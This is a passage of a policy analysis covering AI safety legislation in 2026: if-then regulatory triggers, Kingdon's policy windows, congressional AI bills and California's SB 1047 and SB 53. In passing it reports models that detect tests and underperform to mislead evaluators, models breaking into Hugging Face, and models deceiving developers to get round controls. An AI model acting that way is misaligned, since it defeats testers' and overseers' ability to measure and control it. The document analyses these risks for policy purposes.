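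Some researchers will object that policy isn't NeurIPS's job. Bommasani answers that the conference already accepts papers on AI policy and that the chosen questions would depend mainly on technical expertise. Others will say that the field is too divided. Bommasani replies that climate scientists were divided too, and that people who disagree about a risk can still agree on how to measure it. The 2026 Singapore Consensus, by Bengio and colleagues, provides some support for this, though it is easier to agree on what to study than on which findings to trust.

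Industry influence is a more serious problem, because NeurIPS depends heavily on money from AI companies. Bommasani thinks conflict-of-interest rules like those for peer review can manage it. But companies would have much more reason to influence this process than peer review, because its statements would affect what every large developer has to do, whereas peer reviewers judge one paper at a time.

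Consensus can also hide the risks that worry people most. Bommasani acknowledges a criticism that IPCC reports tend to favour expected outcomes, on which scientists can agree, and to play down extreme ones. AI experts disagree most about extreme risks, so officials might learn far more from a similar process about benchmark quality than about catastrophe. Such a process could also be too slow, since the IPCC has produced six main reports in 37 years.

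The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has weakened the case for a new body since Bommasani wrote. Its mandate is to document both agreement and disagreement among scientists, and the United Nations University's *Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation* (2025) notes that people often compare it to the IPCC. The panel plans to publish its next annual report in time for a meeting of governments in May 2027. Bommasani warns that parallel efforts to form a consensus can split a field further, which now counts against NeurIPS running its own.

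The surveys still seem worth trying, because they cost little and don't require anyone to agree. With a result such as "80% of evaluation researchers would not rely on this test", an official would know how to weigh the testimony of the two witnesses at a hearing.

### Rules that allow for doubt

Some measures work without a consensus, and disclosure duties are the simplest. Nearly everyone in this dispute supports them. Bengio and colleagues also ask policymakers to set up reporting by frontier developers to generate evidence. To be worthwhile, a disclosure rule should require facts that could change a later decision. For example, the number of accounts a developer closed because users sought help with weapons is a figure a regulator can compare from year to year, while a request to "describe your approach to safety" can be answered with an essay.

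A legislature can also write what is often called an if-then rule, a duty that begins only if a later finding meets a condition. The 20 researchers point out that governments already use such rules in fiscal, climate and disaster policy. People who disagree about when a danger will appear, or whether it ever will, can still agree on what should happen if it does. AI companies make similar promises voluntarily. In 2025, 12 published or updated frameworks for managing risks as their models became more capable, although the frameworks differ in the risks they cover and in what would trigger a response.

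A legal version might read:

> If at least two of three approved laboratories find that the model makes novices significantly more likely to complete a listed hazardous task than a search engine does, the developer must restrict the relevant functions within 30 days. The regulator may lift the restriction if later tests show otherwise.

This clause settles how much evidence is enough before anyone knows the result. Suppose each laboratory has a 5% chance of raising a false alarm about a harmless model and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. The chance that at least two of the three raise a false alarm is

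3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ ≈ 0.7%,

and the chance that at least two detect a real effect is

3 × 0.8² × 0.2 + 0.8³ ≈ 90%.

A legislature that wants to catch more dangerous models could let a single laboratory trigger the duty. This would raise detection to about 99%, but it would also raise the chance of restricting a harmless model to about 14%. Researchers can supply these figures so that elected officials can decide which mistake they would rather risk.

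The calculation assumes that the laboratories make their mistakes independently. A model that detects tests and underperforms in them could mislead all three laboratories, and the safety report finds that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. A drafter can add a trigger that doesn't depend on testing, such as a confirmed incident, but such a trigger would usually take effect only after something had gone wrong.

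## Research schedules, long-run scenarios and legislative calendars

A legal duty that depends on test results takes months to draft, but there may be only a few weeks when a legislature is willing to pass it. A proposal with good evidence and sound legal authority can therefore fail because it arrives when nobody is ready to vote on it.

### Kingdon's policy windows

In the late 1970s the political scientist John Kingdon interviewed people who worked on federal health and transport policy, to find out why Washington takes up some subjects and ignores others. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) he described three processes that run largely separately:

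- Problems. Officials come to see a condition as something the government should fix, often after a disaster or a bad statistic.
- Proposals. Specialists inside and outside government write, criticise and combine ideas for years, whether or not anyone in power is interested.
- Politics. Elections, the public mood and changes of personnel affect what leaders want to spend their time on.

In John Kingdon's account, a policy window is a short period when problems, proposals and politics meet. Some windows open on a known date, such as when a law comes up for renewal, and others open without warning. They close when Congress passes legislation, when attention moves on or when the people who cared leave office. Windows usually close before anyone can develop a proposal from scratch, so advocates keep one ready and wait for a problem it could plausibly solve. Kingdon also found that proposals tend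 to survive the wait if they are technically workable and officials can expect to afford them.

Gary Mucciaroni objected in *The Garbage Can Model and the Study of Policy Making* (1992) that Kingdon separates the three processes too sharply. In AI policy, the same companies often describe the danger and propose the remedy. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI was urging congressional offices to pass safety legislation immediately while promoting its own plan for national requirements. An academic who has waited years for a policy window may find that a company has already attached its own proposal to the problem.

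### Two calendars

AI researchers publish quickly by academic standards, but many government deadlines are shorter still.

| Research | Time | US government | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2025: paper deadline to decision | 18 weeks | White House request for comments on its 2025 AI Action Plan | 37 days |
| NeurIPS 2025: paper deadline to conference | 29 weeks | The same request to the finished plan | 24 weeks |
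| Journals: submission to publication | 9 to 18 months on average, depending on the field | An agency's budget request to the start of the budget year | about 13 months |
| National Science Foundation grant: application to end of project | about 3½ years | Term of a House member | 2 years |

The journal figures come from *The publishing delay in scholarly peer-reviewed journals* (Björk and Solomon, 2013). The grant figure assumes six months for a decision and three years of work. If a researcher applies for a grant on the first day of a Congress and publishes the results in a journal, the paper will appear four to five years later, during the third Congress and after every House seat has been up for election twice.

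NeurIPS took 126 days just to review papers in 2025. Few people who study frontier models wait that long, because they can post a preprint as soon as they finish. Even so, they often can't run a new study in time for Congress. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, and the House was due to leave Washington about 59 days later. *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that by late August Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted a committee to take up a frontier AI bill in September and add language on containing models. A researcher who already had a workable definition of containment could have sent it to his office right away.

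Funding takes longer to arrange. US agencies send their budget requests to the White House around September, about 13 months before the fiscal year in question begins. If a researcher persuades an agency in December 2026 to hire more testers, the agency will already have sent its request for the year starting in October 2027. Unless the agency moves money from another programme or Congress adds some, the testers can't start until October 2028.

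State legislatures offer researchers more chances. By June 2026, legislators in 48 states had introduced 1,346 AI bills that year, according to Transformer. But their calendars vary widely, and a researcher who misses a session may wait a long time for the next. The Texas legislature meets in regular session for only 140 days every two years.

### The Insight Forums, 2023–24

In 2023 the Senate faced a problem in AI and had a leader willing to act on it, but senators did not yet have a proposal they could agree on. ChatGPT had come out the previous November. In May 2023 about 350 researchers, executives and engineers signed a statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, said that month that "we have got to move fast", but not so fast as to pass flawed legislation.

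Schumer and three colleagues from both parties then asked experts for ideas at nine AI Insight Forums between September and December. The forums were mostly held behind closed doors, and one covered long-term risks and doomsday scenarios. In May 2024 the senators published a 31-page roadmap. It proposed at least $32 billion a year for AI outside defence, but mostly encouraged the Senate's committees to consider legislation. For instance, it left the committees to decide whether developers should be liable for harm.

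Technology companies welcomed the roadmap. Maya Wiley, a civil rights leader who had taken part in the discussions, called it "scant on details", especially on preventing harm. Roll Call's *Senate AI ‘road map’ potentially a dangerous detour, critics say* noted that the roadmap did not mention extinction, the danger that had added to the urgency a year earlier. Critics also wanted more on everyday harms, such as software that wrongly denies people jobs or housing.

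The eight months between the first forum and the roadmap used up much of the time left before the next federal election, which was more than a year away when the forums began and less than six months away when the roadmap appeared. Rumman Chowdhury, who had briefed the senators, told Roll Call that the group was unlikely to have advanced specific legislation in an election year when voters cared mainly about inflation and the economy. That Congress ended in January 2025 without passing a general AI law.

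Kingdon's account explains part of this, since the senators used the policy window to look for proposals instead of passing one. But some bills were ready. Senator Amy Klobuchar's committee sent the full Senate three on AI and elections, a narrow subject with an obvious deadline, and none became law.

### September 2026

By the next legislative window, Congress had plenty of proposed text. In March 2026 the White House published a legislative framework and said it wanted a bill that year, but Axios' *White House AI rollout exposes widening rift* reported that Republicans were divided over child safety, copyright and data centres. Obernolte and Trahan released their discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, on 4 June.

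Much of that draft was specific enough to act on. It would require frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risk, defined as a foreseeable and material risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in property damage. Breaches could cost a developer up to $1 million a day. The loudest objections were to the preemption of state laws. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, ran advertisements in Trahan's home state against a ban on state AI laws, and its president called preemption a "generational mistake", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

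The draft also came late. When a reporter asked Senator Maria Cantwell, the top Democrat on the Commerce Committee, whether Congress could pass an AI bill that year, she answered, "It's June." Semafor reported that many Democrats preferred to wait until after the election, when they might have more control over the result. In July the sponsors introduced the FRONTIER Act, a narrower bill drawn from the larger draft, according to Baeza Garcia (2026) in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. The new bill kept the audits and incident reports. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) listed five original cosponsors.

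In early September the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned, warning that the race to build self-improving models might lead to human extinction. Industry leaders also gave grim warnings. The House was due to break at the end of the following week and return in early November. CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026) reported that some House Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson to postpone the recess until members had passed AI safeguards. Johnson said the companies could regulate themselves, and President Trump called the issue a "hoax".

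Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) listed several bipartisan bills but found that none had a critical mass of support. The Senate majority leader, John Thune, was still negotiating a bill with Klobuchar that nobody outside the talks had seen. His deputy, John Barrasso, pointed to the tight timetable and other priorities. In the House, eleven AI bills had cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

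Senator John Kennedy planned to seek unanimous consent for a bill requiring an AI "kill switch". This is the fastest route available, and it lets the Senate pass a bill without a recorded vote if no senator objects. Kennedy told Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, that any other AI bill would be impossible before the election, and probably in the weeks after it.

A week later, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would permanently prohibit superintelligent systems and pause advanced development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison. Several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill, but it faced "long odds" in a Republican Congress (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial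 superintelligence*). Even the Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group, praised the sponsors without endorsing the ban and asked for "a more measured approach" (Roll Call, 2026, *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*).

In September 2026, the main obstacle was political disagreement, which better drafting could have done little to resolve. Republican leaders disagreed about whether Congress should act at all. Democrats expected to win at least one chamber, so they had reason to hold out for a bill they liked better, and McDaniel reported that they seemed ready to wait.

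### Where the bills stand

The Democrats won both chambers in November and will take control in January 2027. Trahan has since revised the FRONTIER Act so that it no longer preempts stronger state laws and gives the government power to block dangerous models. Obernolte, the Republican who led the original version, hasn't formally joined the new one, though Hashim and colleagues report that the two are still talking. Waiting led to a tougher bill but may have lost Obernolte's support.

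The superintelligence ban hasn't passed either, but parts of the idea have spread. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (2026), Casar now wants the next Congress to prioritize a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement (AI that builds better AI). Hickenlooper (2026), a Democratic senator, asked the candidates for majority leader to consider such a ban. The SAFE AI Act, unlike the September bill, has a Republican backer. It would let the Commerce Department's AI testing centre limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities and require human oversight of the research.

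Any of these bills that haven't become law when the current Congress ends on 3 January will lapse. Members can reintroduce the same text the next day, but they will have to start the legislative process again, and Trump can veto whatever passes until his term ends in January 2029.

The new majority may also spend its first months deciding which committee should handle AI. Hickenlooper suggested a Senate select committee, and Chris Van Hollen, who is challenging Schumer for the leadership, prefers a joint committee of both chambers, according to *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan* (Giella, 2026). House Democrats have discussed a House select committee, though LaCasse notes that members of committees that already work on AI may resist it.

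### Harms beyond the next election

To prevent a distant harm, officials have to spend money and use up political support now. If the measure works, the benefit comes years later, when someone else is in office, and nobody sees it because the disaster doesn't happen.

Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, found that voters in American presidential elections rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief but not for spending on preparedness. They estimated that a dollar of preparedness prevented about $15 of later damage. An official who wants to be re-elected can therefore fully believe a warning and still spend too little on prevention.

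Current issues also draw complaints from constituents. Hickenlooper's letter is partly about catastrophic risk, but it first mentions young people who can't find entry-level work, families worried about energy bills and farmers worried about water for data centres.

Delay can be reasonable, too, because later officials will know more. How long they can afford to wait depends on how much time is left after the government has done its part:

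slack = time until the harm − time to pass a law and put it into effect

If a harm is 15 years away and passing a law takes three, officials can wait up to 12 years for better evidence. If the harm is two years away, they are already a year late. Officials can't do this calculation when a researcher presents a scenario without a range of dates, and a busy official can easily assume that the harm is far off.

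### When the forecasts moved closer

In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group best known for its scenario *AI 2027*, sharply shortened its forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. All the forecasters in the update now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down a great deal. Before the update, the most aggressive forecast among them was a 50% chance of this before 2029. Nextgov/FCW's *'I was seriously wrong'* (2026) reported that another group, Sentinel, had moved its forecast for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028.

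This matters for elected officials because House members elected in November 2026 serve until January 2029, when Trump's term also ends. Sentinel's old date fell after that month, and its new one falls before it. Senators elected in November 2026 serve until January 2033, so even the old date fell within their terms. If term length were the whole explanation, these senators should have been worried all along.

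The warnings politicians repeat have also become more immediate. The 2024 roadmap left out extinction, but Hickenlooper now writes of a growing risk of catastrophe "in the short term". He wants a plan for the first day of the new Senate. Van Hollen wants enforceable guardrails immediately and a long-term framework later. Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* (2026) described Senate Democrats debating how to introduce guardrails quickly.

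The forecasts probably account for little of this. The FRONTIER Act and the superintelligence ban both came before the AI Futures Project's update. Subramanyam's containment language followed the Hugging Face break-in, and people close to the talks between Klobuchar, Thune and Senator Ted Cruz said Coxon's resignation had largely prompted their bill. Van Hollen cited recent cyber disruptions. Real incidents and an insider's warning probably moved these politicians more, although the same technical progress lies behind the incidents, the warning and the forecasts.

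### Did shorter forecasts make proposals easier to act on?

The new forecasts made the subject more urgent, but they also ruled out some options. If Congress passed the SAFE AI Act on 1 July 2027, which would be quick, most of its measures would take effect on 1 January 2029, after an 18-month wait. That would have left about two years to spare under Sentinel's old forecast, but would probably be too late under either group's new one. The act's emergency power to halt a model has no such wait, so it becomes more valuable as the forecast dates move closer.

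Setting up a new regulator takes even longer. Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in July 2010. The bureau opened a year later, and its rule requiring lenders to check that borrowers can repay a mortgage took effect in January 2014. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act deals with this delay by pausing advanced AI development while the government builds the new department. The pause would hold however slowly the department hired staff, but if the department took as long as the mortgage rule did, developers would have to stop for more than three years. Companies would fight a pause of that length much harder than an 18-month wait, which makes the bill less likely to pass.

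Shorter forecasts also make the ban's definitions a more urgent problem. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, covers a system that can match or exceed human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. Such a system was hypothetical a few years ago, but models on sale in 2026 already match most people at many kinds of work, so the department would have to decide at once whether existing products were illegal. To do that, it would need to know which tasks count, which humans to compare the models with and how much modification is "easy". Researchers could help by proposing tests, but forecasting when superintelligence will arrive doesn't answer any of these questions.

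The executive branch can act faster than Congress. In early December the White House's SI Force gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors, according to Hashim and colleagues. Congress couldn't normally pass a bill in that time. But the next administration could drop such a demand just as quickly, as the revocation of the 2023 executive order suggests.

Committee rivalry is another obstacle that an earlier date doesn't remove. *Congress's Bipartisan AI Regulation Push Is Stalling on Committee Turf Fights* (Faisal, 2026) attributes much of the delay to committees competing for control, though it is a second-hand account that draws on the New York Times. If that's right, a nearer deadline might persuade the committees to compromise, or it might make each of them value control of the subject more.

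Forecast dates can also move later. The AI Futures Project published *AI 2027* in April 2025, later pushed its dates back, and then brought them forward again in November 2026. A senator who justified a law by saying a machine would arrive in 2027 would be in an awkward position if it hadn't arrived by 2028. An adviser can reduce this risk by favouring measures that are useful under several dates. A power to halt a model after a confirmed incident, for example, does little harm if the incident comes five years later than expected.

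### Faster evidence and people already in place

Some researchers have changed their own publication schedules. The International AI Safety Report came out in its first full edition in January 2025 and its second in February 2026. Two shorter updates were released in between because the report's experts had decided that a yearly report couldn't keep up with the field. The October 2025 update covered new capabilities and their implications for risk, and the November 2025 update covered technical safeguards and risk management.

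An official working on a rule that November could therefore use a summary that was weeks old instead of ten months old. But nearly nine months passed before the October update, longer than many consultations last, and a summary can include only what other researchers have already found. The report also deliberately makes no policy recommendations, so an official with an up-to-date copy still needs someone to turn it into policy options.

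Another way to save time is to place researchers in the legislature before an opportunity to legislate arises. The American Association for the Advancement of Science normally closes applications for its policy fellowships on 1 November, for a start the following September. In 2023 it took two months to set up a special congressional fellowship for AI experts. Booth, the Senate banking adviser, was one of the fellows. An adviser who already works in the office can answer a question the same day, without knowing in advance which bill will advance.

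A fellowship is still a stopgap, because fellows usually leave after a year or two and take much of what they have learned with them. Transformer also reports criticism that technology fellowships too often have links to the industry. Germany's parliament has kept a permanent technology assessment office, which published a study of generative AI six months after ChatGPT appeared. The US Congress had a similar office but abolished it in the 1990s. A permanent office can start work as soon as a subject becomes urgent because, unlike a new fellowship, it already has money and staff.

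### The risk of hurried law

Legislating quickly also carries risks. President George W. Bush signed the USA PATRIOT Act on 26 October 2001, 45 days after the September 11 attacks. The Justice Department had sought some of its surveillance powers for years, so the text was ready when the policy window opened. As Kingdon's account predicts, a crisis gives an advantage to whoever already has a finished proposal. Policy windows are therefore a risk as well as an opportunity, because that proposal may have been written for a different problem.

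The kill-switch bills of 2026 show that when Congress hurries, it can miss the question of who should decide on a shutdown. Kennedy's bill leaves that decision to the companies, while a House bill from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown. Passing Kennedy's bill by unanimous consent would have meant choosing between these approaches without a debate. OpenAI's Chris Lehane argued that month for "a bias toward meaningful action over policy perfection". That advice is sensible for a reporting duty, which a legislature can easily correct, but much less so for a power to shut down software that hospitals and banks may rely on.

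Legislators often give a hurried law an expiry date so that they have to review it. In the PATRIOT Act, Congress set 16 provisions to expire at the end of 2005, but it later made 14 of them permanent. An expiry date can also endanger a law that works. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 lets companies share information about cyber threats without breaking antitrust law. A long-term renewal has stalled, partly over objections to the federal cybersecurity agency, so the Great American AI Act would extend the law to 2035.

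## California's two frontier AI bills, 2024 to 2026

California's legislature passed two bills on frontier models, a year apart and by similar margins. Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced both. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the first and signed the second. In between, he asked a group of academics for advice, so comparing the two texts gives some idea of what the advice changed.

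### SB 1047

Senate Bill 1047, introduced in February 2024, had three sponsors, the California term for outside groups that promote a bill: Economic Security California Action, Encode Justice and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. The last is the political arm of the research nonprofit that published the 2023 statement on extinction risk, so AI safety researchers had ties to the bill from the start. Yoshua Bengio supported it, but other researchers opposed it, including Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, who argued in Fortune that it would harm American AI.

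The final text, California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a computing cost above $100 million, along with some expensive fine-tuned versions of them. It set out what a developer had to do at each stage:

- Before training, the developer had to secure the model against theft, be able to shut down every copy it controlled, and write a safety protocol that described its tests and the conditions for a shutdown.
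- Before release, it had to assess whether the model could cause "critical harm" and keep records detailed enough for an outsider to repeat the tests. It could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm.
- After that, it had to hire an independent auditor every year and report safety incidents to the state's attorney general within 72 hours.

Critical harm included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also included mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, or from a model doing something that would be a serious crime if a person did it.

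The attorney general could sue a developer that broke these rules. If the violation hurt someone, damaged property or created an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, or 30% for a repeat violation. For a model that only just met the $100 million threshold, those maximums were about $10 million and $30 million.

Legislators changed the bill's standard of care before passing it. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), a June analysis for members, the protocol had to give "reasonable assurance" that the developer wouldn't produce a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Developers could fairly object that nobody knew how to give such assurance. The bill left another committee in August with what Campus Technology's *California AI Regulation Bill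 Advances to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024) called significant amendments, and the version that passed required "reasonable care" instead.

Courts apply the reasonable care test in ordinary negligence cases. A judge can assess whether a developer behaved as a sensible developer would without deciding whether the model is safe. The final text of SB 1047 listed factors for a court to consider, including the quality of the developer's safety protocol, how faithfully the developer had followed it, and how it compared with those of similar developers. A judge would still have needed expert witnesses, and the field had few settled practices.

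The amendments also removed a proposed state division that would have accredited the auditors. They left a nine-member Board of Frontier Models to approve regulations and guidance.

The business groups California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and Chamber of Progress opposed the bill. In an economic analysis on the California Chamber's website, Encina Advisors (2024) argued that AI companies might move to other states, and noted that California had 32 of the 50 private AI companies that Forbes listed as most promising. Some critics also feared the bill would harm startups and open-source models, which anyone can download and modify. In its June analysis, the committee told members that downloaded models would not contain "an immutable kill switch" and that the bill created no licensing regime.

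In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz described the safeguards as mostly having a safety policy, disclosing it and following it. That describes the protocol well but leaves out the ban on releasing a model with an unreasonable risk, the part developers had most reason to fear.

The Assembly passed the bill 48 to 16 and the Senate passed it 30 to 9, according to the encyclopedia entry *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*.

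### The veto

Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) he agreed with Wiener that California couldn't wait for a catastrophe, and he accepted that the state might have to act without Congress. He gave three main objections:

1. The bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. Smaller, specialised ones might prove just as dangerous, so the public could get a "false sense of security".
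2. It ignored how people used a model. It put strict standards on basic functions and took no account of whether a system made critical decisions or handled sensitive data.
3. It wasn't based on "an empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems and their capabilities.

These objections were hard to turn into a bill. Drafters would have had to widen the bill to meet the first and leave out low-risk uses to meet the second. The third was a request for evidence that didn't specify what finding would be enough.

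Newsom's veto message began by claiming that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. This is almost certainly the Forbes figure that Encina Advisors used, although the Forbes list covered only privately held companies. Newsom's staff could have taken the figure directly from Forbes, so it doesn't show that the opponents' briefing persuaded him. But he also wrote that the bill might curtail innovation, and the companies' worries were well known. Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund called the veto an "unnecessary and dangerous gamble" in a California State Senate release.

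### The working group

On the day of the veto, Newsom also announced that he had enlisted leaders in the field to help the state (*Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley*, Los Angeles Times, 2024). Li, who had opposed SB 1047, led the group that followed with Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former state supreme court justice who ran the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Jennifer Chayes, the dean of computing at Berkeley.

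Newsom asked them for a report on how California should use and govern generative AI, including guardrails against material risks. They concentrated on frontier models and left out jobs and the environmental effects of data centres.

Rishi Bommasani, who later proposed the NeurIPS consensus process, and Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment led the writing. The group ran no experiments. It took its account of AI's abilities and risks largely from the first International AI Safety Report, and drew lessons from the early internet, the tobacco industry and oil companies' knowledge of climate change. Twenty-four named reviewers examined the March 2025 draft, including Bengio, Arvind Narayanan and Brandie Nonnecke, a board member of the state privacy agency. The group also collected comments through a feedback form. It published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* on 17 June 2025, nearly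 nine months after the veto.

The report did not endorse any bill. It answered Newsom's demand for empirical evidence partly by broadening the term to include modelling, simulation and historical comparison. The group argued that people can predict a nuclear weapon would do great harm without watching one explode. The report's account of what had changed since the veto was probably the closest thing to a trajectory analysis that anyone gave the governor. It noted that an OpenAI model had outperformed 94% of expert virologists and that Anthropic had added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution.

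A drafter could use at least five of the recommendations:

- Require developers to publish their safety practices and the results of tests before release.
- Encourage independent evaluation, and protect outside testers from legal action.
- Consider protecting whistleblowers who report a danger even if the company has broken no law.
- Require developers to report incidents, and let users report them voluntarily.
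- Make thresholds easy to update, including the choice of what to measure.

The report's eight principles didn't name an enforcing agency, a penalty or a cost, so legislators had to supply those.

### SB 53

Wiener already had a second bill, SB 53, under way. The Senate passed it 37 to 0 in May 2025, when it dealt mainly with whistleblowers and CalCompute, a planned public computing cluster for researchers and startups. On 8 July, three weeks after the working group reported, Wiener amended the bill to add safety and transparency duties. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's July 2025 analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)*, still had the old subject line, "CalCompute: foundation models: whistleblowers".

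More amendments followed on 5 September. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. *Governor Newsom signs SB 53* (Governor of California, 2025) praised its "commonsense guardrails".

SB 53 applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the same threshold as in SB 1047. Most duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year. The law defines catastrophic risk as the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage. The Great American AI Act, the later federal draft, uses much the same definition.

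SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a framework that explains how it tests for catastrophic risk, what safeguards it uses, whether outsiders check them and how it protects its model weights. The developer must also publish a report with each new frontier model and regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of the risks from models it uses internally. According to the same committee's September 2025 analysis, the law sets no particular standard for these documents. But a developer that doesn't follow its own framework is breaking the law. This makes voluntary promises enforceable, though it also gives cautious developers a reason to promise less.

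Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services, and 24 hours to alert the appropriate authorities if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The public can also report incidents.

The law protects whistleblowers who assess or manage the risk of critical incidents if they reasonably believe that the company has broken the law or that its work poses a specific and substantial catastrophic danger. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous internal channel for reports and monthly updates on the company's response.

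Under SB 53, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company that takes in $500 million. SB 53 is still stricter than SB 1047 in one respect, because it allows a fine for a missing or false document even if nobody has been harmed, whereas SB 1047's percentage penalties required harm or an imminent threat.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (law) |
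|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Take reasonable care to prevent critical harm; don't release a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report on new models and incidents |
| Evidence needed | Proof that the developer was careless or the risk unreasonable, probably from expert witnesses | Proof that a document is missing or false, or that the developer didn't follow its framework |
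| Enforcer | Attorney general, with rules from a state agency and a new board | Attorney general, with incident reports going to the Office of Emergency Services |
| Cost to the state | No figure in the June 2024 committee analysis | About $2 million a year for eight Justice Department posts; $2.5 million to plan CalCompute |

The cost figures for SB 53 come from the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025). The Justice Department's estimate includes the cost of reviewing incident reports, but the September amendments gave that job to the Office of Emergency Services, so the state's actual spending is probably divided differently among agencies.

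### What happened in 2026

The law took effect on 1 January 2026, but the public has little information with which to judge its enforcement. Incident and whistleblower reports are exempt from California's public records law, and the state's first anonymised summaries aren't due until January 2027.

The break-ins that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in the summer exposed a possible gap in SB 53. The law counts a loss of control as a critical incident only if it causes death or injury. An incident that hurts nobody can still count if a model deceives its developer to get around its controls, but only outside a test designed to provoke this and only if it materially increases catastrophic risk. It isn't clear that the break-ins met this definition. SB 1047's broader definition would have required developers to report a model acting on its own, or a critical failure of controls, if the event demonstrably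 increased the risk of critical harm. Wiener's colleagues had narrowed several of SB 53's incident categories to cases of actual harm in the September 2025 amendments.

In September 2026, Newsom responded to the alarm over these incidents by ordering state agencies to develop new safety rules, reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026).

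He had also just signed two auditing laws. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) reported that they create a framework for independent organisations to assess AI systems. SB 813 sets criteria for designating these organisations. AB 1405 gives a state agency until 1 January 2029 to open a registry of AI auditors, and from that date only registered auditors may carry out the audits that companies need to comply with state law. The Business Software Alliance objected that California was building its own system while national and international standards were still developing, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). OpenAI supported both bills.

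As Xinhua describes them, these laws determine who may audit but don't restore SB 1047's requirement that every covered developer hire an auditor. That requirement would have started in January 2026, three years before the registry is due, and might have forced companies to hire auditors before anyone had agreed what a competent audit involved. The new laws should avoid this problem, but frontier developers may not face compulsory audits for years.

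At the end of the month Newsom signed more bills, most of them about particular uses of AI. One stops employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or dismiss workers, a ban no other US state has (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills*, 2026). Another makes gene synthesis companies verify their customers and check what genetic material they send out (Governor of California, *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger*, 2026). These bills are closer than SB 53 to the approach Newsom asked for in 2024, when he complained that SB 1047 ignored how people used AI.

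### Better advice or a smaller request?

SB 53 may have succeeded because the working group turned a research dispute into recommendations that legislators could use. The timing supports this, since Wiener added the main safety duties three weeks after the group's report came out. The Secure AI Project, which co-sponsored the bill, and its allies matched parts of it to four recommendations: published safety practices, reports on testing, incident reporting and whistleblower protection.

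But most of these ideas were already in SB 1047.

| Working group's advice | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Publish safety practices and test results | Safety protocol and audit report, both redacted | Framework and a report on each new model |
| Independent evaluation | Yearly audit | Developer discloses whether it used outside evaluators |
| Incident reports from developers and the public | Developers only | Both |
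| Protect whistleblowers even if no law is broken | Yes, including contractors | Yes, but only employees who work on these risks |
| Thresholds that are easy to update | A state agency could change the compute threshold | A state department can only recommend changes |

SB 53 is closer to the advice on publication and public incident reports, but SB 1047 was closer on the other three points. Neither bill gave outside testers the legal protection the working group suggested.

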